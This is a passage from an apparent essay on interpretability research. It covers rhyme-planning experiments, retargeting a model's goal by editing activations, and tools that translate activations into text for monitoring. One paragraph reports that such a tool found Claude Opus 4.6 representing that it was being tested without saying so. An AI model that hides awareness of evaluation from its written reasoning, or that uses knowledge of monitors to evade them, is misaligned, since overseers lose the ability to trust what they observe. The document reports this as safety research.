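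In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui reached a less general conclusion. They could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in three families of models, but copying activations between runs showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information.

The difference may come from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues used whichever layer and position had the strongest effect, which could be the last word of the first line instead of the line break. An edit there might change how the model represents that word's sound. The edit would then have given the model wrong information about the first line instead of a new plan, and the model would rhyme correctly with a word that is not in the poem.

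### Tools for finding a goal

To retarget a language model from the inside, an engineer first has to find the right activations. The rhyme study shows why it is hard to explain fully how a model works. It used a second network that only approximates the original and does not explain why attention heads fetch information from one token rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues found the resulting explanations satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those captured only a small part of what the model does.

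Lindsey, the study's first author, later reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability researchers had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving easier than explaining networks completely. Anthropic already uses tools that do this to monitor its models, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Lindsey expects them to become more important because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift by December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

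One of these translation tools uses two copies of the model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the first copy to describe an activation in words and the second to reconstruct the activation from the description. With the tool, they found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 represented that someone was testing it but did not write this down. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

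The second copy turns text into activations, so an engineer might also be able to edit a description of the agent's goal and insert the resulting activations into the model. The engineer would need further tests to tell whether the edit had changed the goal or only a belief or a plan.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool, the J++ lens, which applies a single matrix at each layer to show which concepts the model represents there. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that most individual neurons are understandable even in very large models, so researchers may not need a second network to untangle them. If this is right, it would make the search for a goal easier but would not show that the model keeps its goal in one place.

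Outsiders can use some of these tools on open models because the researchers have released code and trained versions. People who can only send text to a closed model can give it a new task, but they cannot inspect its activations to see whether that task has replaced its previous goal.
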